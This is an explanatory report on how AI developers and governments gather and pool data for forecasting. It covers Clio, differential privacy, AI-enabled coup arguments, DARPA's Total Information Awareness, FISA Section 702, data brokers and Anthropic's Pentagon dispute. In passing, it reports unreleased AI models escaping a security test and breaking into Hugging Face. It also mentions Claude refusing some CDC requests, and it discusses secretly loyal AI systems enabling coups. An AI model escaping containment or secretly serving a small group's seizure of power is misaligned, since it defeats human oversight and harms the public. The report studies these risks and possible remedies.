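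### What developers may keep and train on

Developers give themselves much more freedom with consumers' data than with businesses' data. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, as reproduced by the terms-monitoring service ConductAtlas, the company may use consumers' material to improve Claude and "to develop other products and services", including by training models, unless they opt out of training. If they opt out, Anthropic still trains on feedback they send and on material it flags for safety review.

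Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company will remove a deleted conversation from its systems within 30 days. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep her data for up to five years without her name attached. It may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. She can turn training off later, but her data will remain in any model Anthropic has already trained on it.

OpenAI's European privacy policy covers files, images, audio, video and the contact lists that users sync, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Europe privacy policy, adding new data categories* (2026). Users can opt out of having their data used for training where OpenAI offers the choice. Under Google's broadly similar 2025 terms for Gemini, Google could use consumers' chats to improve its products unless they changed a setting, but it did not use paying developers' prompts this way.

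| Service | Training | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for consumers | Yes, unless the user opts out | Up to 5 years if the user allows training |
| Claude for businesses | Only if the customer opts in | Depends on the contract and the model |
| ChatGPT for consumers | Yes, unless the user opts out | Depends on the kind of data |
| OpenAI's services for businesses | Only if the customer opts in | None for some customers, 90 days or more in shared workspaces |

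### How well the contract protects a business

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also treat everything a customer submits, and every answer from Claude, as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may use it only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. Business customers need this protection as well as a ban on training because a developer could learn a rival's plans by reading one document. If Anthropic searched a customer's code to plan a competing product, it would very probably be in breach.

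But the customer might not recover much, because the contract excludes lost profits and limits damages to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, as far as the law allows. If a startup paying $200,000 a year lost a $50 million business because Anthropic copied its plans, it could claim at most $200,000 under the contract, though a court could also order Anthropic to stop.

The protection also mainly covers what customers submit and what they get back. It does not clearly cover Anthropic's own records of each customer's usage, which it needs for billing. Facebook could see from Onavo's totals that a rival app was growing, and an AI developer might see from its usage records that a startup whose product runs on its model is growing.

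OpenAI states in *ChatGPT Agents*, a listing in Slack's app directory, that by default it never combines data from different enterprise customers. This promise bears more directly on forecasting, because one company's files reveal that company's plans, but forecasting a whole market would require combining data from many competitors.

Both companies can change their terms. Anthropic introduced its five-year retention period for consumers in 2025, and it can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice, though not retroactively.

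### A dispute over zero retention

Some businesses insist on zero data retention, under which the developer deletes each request after answering it. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) announced that the company would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, on every platform that offered these models, to support its safety work. Its *Service Specific Terms* let the new rule override earlier promises of zero retention.

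The safety argument for retaining data is that an attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. In a forum thread started by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a commenter quotes Anthropic's promise not to use the data for training or any other purpose unrelated to safety. The commenter also objects that Anthropic promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases".

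Enterprise customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement, and in September the company began to drop it. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that a new system will eventually give customers the privacy of zero retention while still detecting misuse. OpenAI had announced a similar system in August. *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's software looks for suspicious patterns in data that the customer controls and sends OpenAI only a signal identifying the type of activity.

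It is still unclear how little the developer will learn from such signals. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI has published few details. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

Still, large customers changed a leading developer's policy in about three months. A developer that studied its customers would risk losing them and their data. Individual consumers have much less bargaining power.

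### Possible access and proven use

Developers are asking for wider access to data as their products do more. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work for Data Teams* advertises plugins that connect ChatGPT to company databases such as Snowflake and Databricks. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that run continuously, each on its own computer, and work across the apps the user connects. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* mentions similar connections for consumers.

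These pages show what could pass through a developer's computers, but they are not evidence that a developer has used a customer's data against a rival. Proof would probably have to come from internal records, as it did with Onavo, linking information from a customer's account to a decision about products, prices or acquisitions.

### What Clio learns from conversations

A developer does not need to read any particular customer's files to learn about a market. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find out how people use Claude without having its staff read their conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes it as a way to draw general patterns from millions of conversations, much as Google Trends does for web searches. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which looks for ways to extract private information from such a system, sets out how it works:

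1. A language model describes what the user wanted in each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. The software groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. It discards clusters that come from too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
4. A language model summarises each remaining cluster.
5. Another model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, with 1 for a summary that still identifies people and 5 for one that contains only general details.

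Anthropic has published findings from Clio, such as the most common uses of Claude and how they differ between languages. A company could run the same kind of software and keep the results to itself. Suppose thousands of people at different firms ask for help moving their records from one company's database to another's. A summary of their requests would name none of them, but its readers would learn that the first company was losing database customers to the second, perhaps months before either reported it.

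### Differential privacy

Clio's steps make it harder to identify anyone, but none of them comes with a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, does. It works by adding random noise to results. A method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

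Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller value of ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Someone who sees the result can therefore learn almost nothing about whether that person was in the data.

Suppose 20,000 people ask about leaving the first database in January and 30,000 in February. To protect each of them with ε = 0.1, the developer can add noise with a typical size of about 14 to each month's count. The noise hides any one person's contribution but barely affects the increase of 10,000, which the developer of a competing database would want to know about.

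The guarantee does not hide a company either. For a group of k people, the factor grows to e^(kε). If 500 of the people work at one firm, the factor is e^50, which is no protection. The developer could treat the whole firm as the unit to protect, but it would have to add noise of about 7,000, and the rise from 20,000 to 30,000 would be hard to see. In a market a hundred times larger, the same noise would hide the firm and leave the trend clear.

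Differential privacy is designed to let people study populations without exposing individuals, so a developer can keep every privacy promise to its users and still gain an advantage over its competitors. The guarantee covers only the published result. The added noise does not stop the developer from reading the original conversations if it still has them.

### The argument for a decisive lead

A developer that sees market changes early has an ordinary strategic advantage, but some writers think the leading developer could gain far more. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far ahead it is and how quickly AI improves after reaching roughly human level. In past technology races, the second competitor was usually a few months to a few years behind. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks,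 the leader might complete that transition before anyone else had started it. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably advance together.

A lead of fixed length becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. If a system's ability doubles every T months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader's system is 2^(L/T) times as capable as its rival's. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of a year, the ratio is only 1.4. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would give a ratio of 64. The pattern holds even though nobody has a unit for measuring general ability or knows what ratio would be decisive.

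*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is about how a small group could seize control of a state. The paper warns of AI workers loyal to one leader, secret loyalties built into AI systems, and a few people having exclusive access to abilities such as strategic planning, hacking and weapons design. Davidson discusses the paper at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

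The danger most relevant to a private forecasting system is exclusive access. Plotters have always needed help from many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. But a company executive with sole access to an AI system that is superb at strategy could make detailed plans without telling anyone.

For a developer, the argument would run roughly as follows:

1. Its newest model is much better at strategy than anything its rivals have.
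2. The company, or a few people inside it, use the model privately.
3. They have the data they need about their rivals.
4. They have the means to carry out the model's plans.
5. They finish before the rivals catch up.

### Do rivals have similar models?

No developer seems far ahead in forecasting, since several companies' systems have roughly matched superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives a ForecastBench score of 68.8 for the best specialised systems and just over 61 for ordinary language models. The gap is substantial, but ordinary models seem to reach the specialised systems' level after about six months.

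Hacking ability has also spread quickly. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported similar incidents within weeks, according to The Indian Express. The incidents may have differed in seriousness, but they suggest that several companies had models with similar hacking skills at about the same time.

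Public comparisons can miss a private lead, though. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, and a developer can use such a model internally for as long as it likes before rivals can test it. Anthropic at first gave access to its Mythos model only to a small group of partners, including big technology companies and banks. Fortune (2026) reported that it added another 150 organisations in June. Anthropic had an advantage over its partners while it alone had the model, and the partners then had a temporary advantage over organisations without access.

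Leads of around half a year look realistic, and a secret one could be somewhat longer. In that time a developer could change prices, copy a product or buy a startup, but it would have very little time to build factories, raise an army or take over a country, however good its plan. This objection would be much weaker if AI began to improve 64-fold in six months.

### Would the developer have the right data?

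AI developers probably know more about companies than about armies. Many firms now keep their code, sales figures and internal documents where an AI system can access them, but a military planning an invasion has strong reasons to keep its orders away from a foreign company's chatbot. OpenAI could not have learned from ordinary users' data whether Putin had given the final order to invade Ukraine in February 2022.

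An AI that can hack might steal the missing data. This is one reason not to multiply the probabilities of the five steps as if they were independent. A model good enough to satisfy the first step would also make the third and fourth easier. But stealing military secrets would be a crime and perhaps an act of war, the victim might well notice, and theft can't reveal a decision that a rival has not yet made.

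Even an AI developer's data on companies may run out when they matter most. A firm that suspects the developer of studying it can switch to another developer's model or run an open one on its own computers. The developer then loses its advantage in forecasting that firm's moves.

### Does it have the means to act?

An AI developer can act on a forecast in an unusual way, by influencing the advice its model gives to millions of people. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to make them go there. If a developer predicted that small firms would soon change their accounting software, its model could help bring about the change by recommending a particular product, and users might never know that the advice served the developer.

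A developer can also withdraw its services. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product, and allow Anthropic to end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. A developer that correctly forecast which customers would become competitors could cut them off early. Those customers could usually switch to another developer, but the disruption might delay them by months.

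None of this gives a developer the power to dictate to a state. Governments have police, courts and soldiers, and can act against a developer that displeases them, as the US Defense Department did in its dispute with Anthropic. *AI-Enabled Coups* counters that once governments have replaced many soldiers and officials with AI, whoever controls the AI will need far fewer people to obey them. That could become a serious danger, but governments would first have to hand over those jobs, and the danger would come much more from control of the AI than from better forecasts.

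The argument therefore seems fairly strong for an ordinary commercial advantage but weak for a decisive advantage based on forecasting. To turn a commercial advantage into a decisive one, a developer would need a sudden acceleration in AI or control of systems that governments depend on.

### What the safety rules cover

Developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. In the versions published by late 2025, OpenAI tested for help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the ability to improve AI itself. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had broadly similar lists, and Google DeepMind's also included harmful manipulation. None of these frameworks limited a company's use of its own model to predict and outmanoeuvre competitors.

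The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has no specific rule on private forecasting. Companies that sign it must assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, hacking, and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to society as a whole, and a regulator might argue that a dangerous concentration of power is one.

In September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

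1. Internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) refers to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack "in unintended ways". The companies want their technology to behave "as intended", but a model that its owner secretly used to forecast a rival's plans would also be behaving as intended. An auditor could find every control working and have no reason to mention the forecasting.

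Some developers have made broader commitments. OpenAI (2026) lists "Democratization" first among the principles behind its policy agenda. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic instructs the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. This might obstruct a coup if Anthropic trains its internal models the same way. It would not affect ordinary business strategy, since trying to predict a competitor's prices is legitimate.

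The clearest limits on an AI developer using its customers' data against them are in commercial contracts and, if the European Commission designates the developer as a gatekeeper, in the Digital Markets Act.

### Possible remedies

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers share powerful abilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has them alone. At the extreme, everyone would get each model as soon as its developer did. This would shorten private leads the most, but it conflicts with the reason Mythos was restricted, the fear that criminals would misuse it. A compromise would be to give early access to competing companies, universities and more than one branch of government. The developer would still have its own data and more computing power than most of these recipients.

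Usage logs would record who inside the company asked which model for what. They would make it riskier for an executive to use a model to plan a takeover or search customers' files, because a colleague or a court might later read the record. But the head of the company may be able to switch the logging off, so somebody outside should hold a copy or at least be able to detect gaps. Anyone who stole the logs would also learn some of the company's most sensitive plans.

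Outside auditors could check a random sample of logged queries. If one query in 10,000 misuses customers' data, a check of 30,000 queries has a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. If only one in a million does, the chance falls to about 3%. Because a single well-chosen query could reveal a rival's plan, auditors would do better to also check which systems can read customers' content and where the results go.

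The accord provides for auditors but, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, does not create a common auditor or set a single testing method. The companies could widen the auditors' task to include private strategic use without waiting for a new law. They would probably be more willing if their competitors had to do the same.

Developers could also disclose which unreleased models they use internally and for what kinds of work. Governments and rivals would then know when a developer was gaining a lead in private. Companies will object that disclosure gives away their plans, and a detailed public list might well do so. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid much of this problem, though rivals would have to trust the regulator to act on it. A brief public statement that a company uses its best model to study competitors would reveal little about its plans, but would give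 those competitors a reason to be more careful about what they type into its products.

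## Total Information Awareness and the limits on pooled government data

An AI developer mostly has the data its customers choose to give it, but a government can demand tax returns and visa applications, intercept messages, and buy much of the rest. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, investigators found that several American agencies had held pieces of information about the hijackers, but nobody had put them together. In January 2002, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, opened an Information Awareness Office to work on this problem. Its main project was Total Information Awareness (TIA).

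### How DARPA planned to find terrorists

An early diagram of the system listed financial, medical, travel, housing and communications records among the data it might search. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes several smaller projects that would have worked together roughly as follows:

1. Genisys would link many databases, so that an analyst could ask one question without knowing which database held the answer.
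2. A second project would read intelligence messages and news reports, starting from known suspects, and pick out connections between people, places and events.
3. A third would compare these connections with models of terrorist groups, to tell a cell from an ordinary group of friends and to notice when it was about to attack.
4. The system would alert analysts to partial matches, and they would work out what might happen next and what the government could do about it.

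DARPA wanted warnings within an hour of a triggering event, and patterns that covered at least 90% of known past attacks by foreign terrorists. Very loose patterns could easily meet the second target, but they would also match huge numbers of innocent people. Terrorists are so rare that most alarms would probably have been false, as with the warnings of nuclear attack that the KGB wanted. DARPA did accept that it would have to show its searches were precise before any agency used them.

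The early evidence was thin. Contractors used public information about the September 11 hijackers to look for measures of a group's contacts that changed when the group went from waiting to preparing an attack. They found some, and DARPA concluded that the method was feasible. But the contractors already knew which group to study and when it had attacked, and with enough measures to choose from, some would probably have changed anyway.

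Another project would have looked for deliberate deception in public sources by comparing statements with known facts and with the adversary's goals. DARPA planned to spend $20 million on it over three years, compared with about $54 million for joining all the pieces into one system.

### The privacy controls

DARPA also planned to spend nearly $14 million on privacy technology. An analyst might first learn only that some records matched a pattern, and would need further permission to see the names. Other software would limit each user's access and keep an unalterable log of every search.

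These ideas were sensible, but DARPA did not expect to finish the software for automatically detecting privacy violations until 2006. DARPA said its tests used only invented data and legally obtained foreign intelligence. TIA was therefore still a research programme when Congress stopped it, and had never been a working database of everyone in the United States.

The controls also depended on the government that ran the system, because hiding names protects people only as long as officials refuse improper requests to reveal them. If a later government relaxed the rules, it would already have the links between the databases.

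### A market for forecasts of the Middle East

The same office paid for the Policy Analysis Market, a prediction market where traders would have bet small sums on matters such as the economic health, political stability and military activity of eight Middle Eastern countries. If a contract pays $1 when a government falls, a price of 20 cents can be read as a 20% chance that it will fall. Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design the market, also wanted prices for combinations of events, which would have given conditional forecasts, such as how stable Jordan would be if American troops left a neighbouring country.

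On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the market as betting on terrorism. The market's website had listed the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat as a sample event. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, before anyone had traded.

Critics said that terrorists could profit from their own attacks, but stakes of tens of dollars would have given them little reason to try. A more serious problem is that plotters could have sold contracts to lower the price and make an attack seem less likely. Defenders of prediction markets reply that better-informed traders would profit by pushing the price back up, as often happens in election markets. But if only the plotters know about a plot, nobody else has the information needed to correct the price.

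### Congress stops the money

Many Americans already distrusted the project. Its director, John Poindexter, had been President Reagan's national security adviser. A jury had convicted him over the Iran-Contra affair, but an appeals court reversed the convictions. The columnist William Safire called TIA a "super-snoop's dream". In early 2003, Congress passed a measure by Wyden. According to the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, it banned the use of TIA against Americans and required a report on the project's likely effectiveness and its effect on privacy. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* (2003) listed technical feasibility among the other questions for Congress.

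DARPA delivered the report in May and renamed the project Terrorism Information Awareness. Poindexter resigned in August after the row over the market, and in September Congress removed the project's funding from the 2004 defence budget.

Despite the ban, Congress still allowed secret funding for tools that processed and analysed foreign intelligence about terrorism. Agencies could use the tools in military operations abroad, or in intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. Congress also let DARPA continue some of the office's other projects, including automatic translation, wargaming and the detection of disease outbreaks.

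In 2006, the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two central parts of TIA had moved to a research agency housed at the National Security Agency (NSA). The software that joined the components was renamed "Basketball", and a project to help analysts and officials work together was renamed "Topsail". Parts of the research survived, but there is no public evidence that anyone completed the original system.

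The ban also did not cover programmes that had never been part of TIA. The NSA had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk since 2001, and Congress ended that collection only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed it.

### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 is American agencies' closest equivalent to a general rule of purpose limitation, the principle that data collected for one purpose may not be freely used for another. The Act bars an agency from disclosing a person's record to another agency without the person's written consent, unless an exception applies. It covers records that an agency looks up by name or personal number.

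The main exception is for "routine use", which lets an agency share records for a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected them. The agency writes and publishes its own list of routine uses, so it can often share more by publishing a new notice. A court can still decide that the new purpose is not compatible, but only if someone with the right to sue learns of the sharing and challenges it.

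### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies require American internet and phone companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures once a year, but not each target. The agencies may not use Section 702 to target Americans or anyone inside the United States. But if an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too, and officials can later search for it without a warrant.

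Congress let Section 702 expire in June 2026. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the Senate had voted 47 to 52 against taking up a renewal and that the House then failed to pass a short extension. The expiry has changed little so far, because existing court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the number of messages collected had not fallen substantially. In November, Senator Mark Warner wanted to attach a renewal to a larger bill. Civil-liberties groups objected that this would prevent a separate vote on requiring a warrant for searches about Americans.

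The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has told Congress that more than 99% of the bureau's searches follow the rules. But *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, says an unpublished court ruling found that agencies used filters to bring up Americans' messages without recording this as a search. Leaving out such searches can inflate the compliance rate. Suppose an agency records 10,000 searches, of which 100 break the rules, and reports 99% compliance. If it also made 5,000 improper searches with filters that it didn't record, the true rate would be 9,900 out of 15,000, or 66%. Because the ruling is secret, the public can't tell how large the real gap is.

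### Buying data

An agency can avoid some of these limits by buying data. Companies called data brokers sell location records from phone apps, usually without names, but combining a few records can identify a person. Suppose a city has a million phones. One in 1,000 is in a certain block of flats at night, and one in 500 is at a certain ministry during working hours. If the two facts are unrelated, only about two phones in the city fit both. One more fact, such as a flight to Geneva last week, may identify a particular official.

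In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. A 1986 law also restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government. Neither clearly covers data the government buys from a broker. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that it did not think it needed a warrant for data it had bought.

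The director of national intelligence's 2024 rules require intelligence agencies to assess and protect sensitive data they buy, but do not require a warrant. The House passed a bill that year to stop agencies buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. In late 2026, more than two dozen groups were still asking Congress to close this "data broker loophole", according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. They argued that AI makes it much cheaper to compile and analyse the data.

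### The order against "information silos"

On 20 March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another. He also told them to seek full access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated aim was to find fraud and waste. The Privacy Act remained in force, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute and this one applied only as far as the law allowed.

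Several agencies soon shared data on a large scale, and people affected by the sharing sued. The early rulings went in different directions:

- **Social Security:** A judge restricted access by the Department of Government Efficiency, a team Trump had set up to cut spending. In June 2025, the Supreme Court let the team use the records while the case continued.
- **Tax:** Immigration officials asked the tax authority for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. One judge had refused in May 2025 to block the agreement behind this. In November, another suspended the sharing because it had probably broken the law on the confidentiality of tax returns.
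- **Medicaid:** In August 2025, a judge stopped immigration officials from using health-insurance records from the states that had sued. In December, he allowed them to use basic details such as addresses, but not medical information.

None of these was a final judgment, but the tax case suggests how to make purpose limitation work. Congress had listed who may see tax records and for what purposes, so the judge had a definite rule to apply. A general requirement that a new use be "compatible" with the old one leaves much more room for argument.

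### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies analysis software can also try to limit what a government does with pooled data. Anthropic tried this in a dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024.

The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

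Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, if an agency may legally buy the location records of millions of people from data brokers, a contract allowing all lawful uses of an AI would presumably let the agency use it to analyse those records. Anthropic also believed that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

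The department answered that elected and appointed officials should decide how the military operates, and that no supplier should have a veto. Department spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. His statement could be sincere and still allow the analysis of purchased data, because he may not regard such analysis as surveillance.

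The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept, and it refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it and declared it a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Anthropic challenged each declaration in a separate court.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had misused a law about the risk of sabotage by an adversary. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum. The government first claimed that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude after delivery, then dropped the claim. After calling Anthropic a danger, the department kept negotiating with the company and told it they were "very close" to a deal.

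In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other declaration by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this second law refers to risks from "any person", which the majority took to include a supplier with no hostile intent. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation. They also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

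Some of the evidence for that fear was weak. Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin notes that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The general worry is more reasonable, because a developer shapes a model's behaviour in training and a customer cannot easily inspect the result. But the government conceded before Lin that this is equally true of other companies' models.

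As of 20 November 2026, the department could exclude Anthropic from its contracts under the second law, but Lin's injunction still blocked the wider measures. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed several similar rulings (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

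Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that day that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He also complained, in remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management. The prohibitions he described are broader than the two restrictions in Lin's account of the negotiations, which Michael had conducted for the department.

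### Can a supplier's terms replace a law?

An AI supplier can refuse to help with legal work that its staff consider dangerous. It can change its terms in weeks, while Congress has argued about purchased data for years without acting. If the supplier's model is much better than its competitors' models, its refusal may prevent the work.

Anthropic could not enforce its terms, though, because they existed only in the contract and it could not directly see how the department used Claude. An American under surveillance would have had no contract with Anthropic and probably no way to learn of a breach.

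The department could also turn to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others who had never raised such concerns. Since leading AI developers seem to be only about half a year apart, one company's refusal may delay the department by months. If every developer refused, the restriction would be much stronger, but a few executives would be making a decision that belongs to voters and their representatives. Those executives could also reverse it whenever a contract became tempting enough.

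The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in court, similarly argues in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that people's privacy should not depend on private negotiations between the military and an AI company, and that Congress should pass a law. A supplier's terms can be a useful extra obstacle while Congress delays, but they are a poor substitute for a law that a court can enforce against the government.

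### Who the rules protect

Someone forecasting a rival's moves will mostly want data about foreigners. The table shows whom each limit protects.

| Limit | Americans | Foreign citizens | Foreign companies | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 ban on funding TIA | Yes | No | No | No |
| Privacy Act | Yes | Mainly permanent US residents | No | No |
| Section 702's limits on targets | Partly, since agencies still collect some of their messages | Only while in the United States | No | No |
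| Rules on buying data | Partly | Very little | No | No |
| Anthropic's surveillance term | Yes, if the customer obeys it | No | No | No |

A 2015 law gives citizens of some allied countries limited rights to sue under the Privacy Act. President Biden went further in a 2022 executive order, which required electronic spying to be proportionate and gave foreigners a way to complain. It also barred agencies from collecting foreign companies' trade secrets for the commercial advantage of American companies, but still let them collect trade secrets for national security. But a president can revoke an executive order without approval from Congress.

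Section 702 allows agencies to look for the plans of foreign governments. Anthropic's terms for the department also permitted analyzing foreign intelligence, so Claude could have helped forecast a rival state's moves without breaching either restriction. The separate American rule on selling bulk data to rival states exists to protect the United States, not its rivals.

An American agency forecasting China's next move would therefore face few legal obstacles under these rules. The harder problem is protecting Americans who deal with China, because the agency's data would include their messages and records, and their protection would depend largely on filters and logs that the agency runs itself.

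## The American rule on bulk data sales to foreign rivals

American law mostly leaves agencies free to collect data about foreign governments. Since April 2025, the Justice Department's Data Security Program has restricted sales of Americans' location records, genomes and other personal data to keep them from the governments of China, Russia and four other countries. A rival denied this data should make worse forecasts, unless it can get the data another way or doesn't need it.

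### Three earlier collections

In 2015, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen the files of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. They had also taken background checks on 21.5 million people, with details of their debts, drug use, relatives and foreign contacts. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. China denied responsibility and blamed criminals.

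The CIA reportedly withdrew officers from the American embassy in Beijing after the theft. The stolen files covered State Department employees but not CIA employees, so China could have looked for spies by checking which of the embassy's listed diplomats were missing from the files. However, there is no public evidence that China used the files to forecast American decisions.

In September 2020, newspapers in several countries reported on a leaked database from Zhenhua Data, a company in Shenzhen. The database held profiles of about 2.4 million people, including politicians, military officers, executives and their relatives. Most of the information came from public sources such as social media and news articles. Christopher Balding, the American academic who received the leak, thought it served Chinese intelligence. Zhenhua denied any link to the Chinese government or military. Nobody has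 published a forecast made with the database, so its value for forecasting is unknown.

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers who broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies, in intrusions that became public in autumn 2024. The hackers took records of who had called whom, covering more than a million people, and intercepted some calls by people in politics. They also reached the systems that the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, which might reveal whom the United States was watching. The American government says the group works for the Chinese state, which China denies.

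A politician's phone calls may reveal what he intends to do, so they should be more useful for forecasting than old personnel files. But the public evidence shows only what data the hackers could reach, not whether anyone used it for forecasting.

These cases raised concern about China's collection of data, but the new rule would have stopped none of them because it deals with a simpler method, buying the data. Two were thefts, and Zhenhua mostly copied public pages. Salt Typhoon became public only after President Biden ordered the rule in February 2024.

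### How phone records exposed military sites

In 2024, journalists obtained a free sample of location data from an American data broker. A letter from 14 members of Congress, published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), says the sample contained 3 billion records from 11 million mobile devices. The journalists found 12,313 devices that seemed to have spent time at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany, and they tracked American personnel on and off their bases.

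A single record in such a file reveals very little. Joining the records works roughly as follows:

1. Each record gives a place, a time and the phone's advertising ID, a number that Apple's or Google's software assigns to the phone.
2. All the records with the same ID form a track of where the phone has been.
3. A public map shows which of those places are military bases. A phone that is at a base every working day probably belongs to someone who works there.

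A few such places may also be enough to identify the owner, but the names hardly matter for forecasting a military operation. Suppose 300 phones usually spend the night at a base, and each is away on 5% of nights. If the absences are independent, about 15 phones are missing on a typical night and seldom more than 25. If 60 are missing on the same night, the unit may have left, or it may be a public holiday, so an analyst would want to see where the phones went.

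Phone location data can sometimes reveal a secret location. The letter describes a 2016 briefing at which a contractor showed senior officers that he could follow phones from American special operations bases to an abandoned cement factory in Syria. Special operations troops and their allies were reportedly gathering there before missions. A rival with the same data might have detected preparations for an operation.

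Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Congress in April 2026 that it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that lawmakers said the Pentagon had never before confirmed such use in an active war zone.

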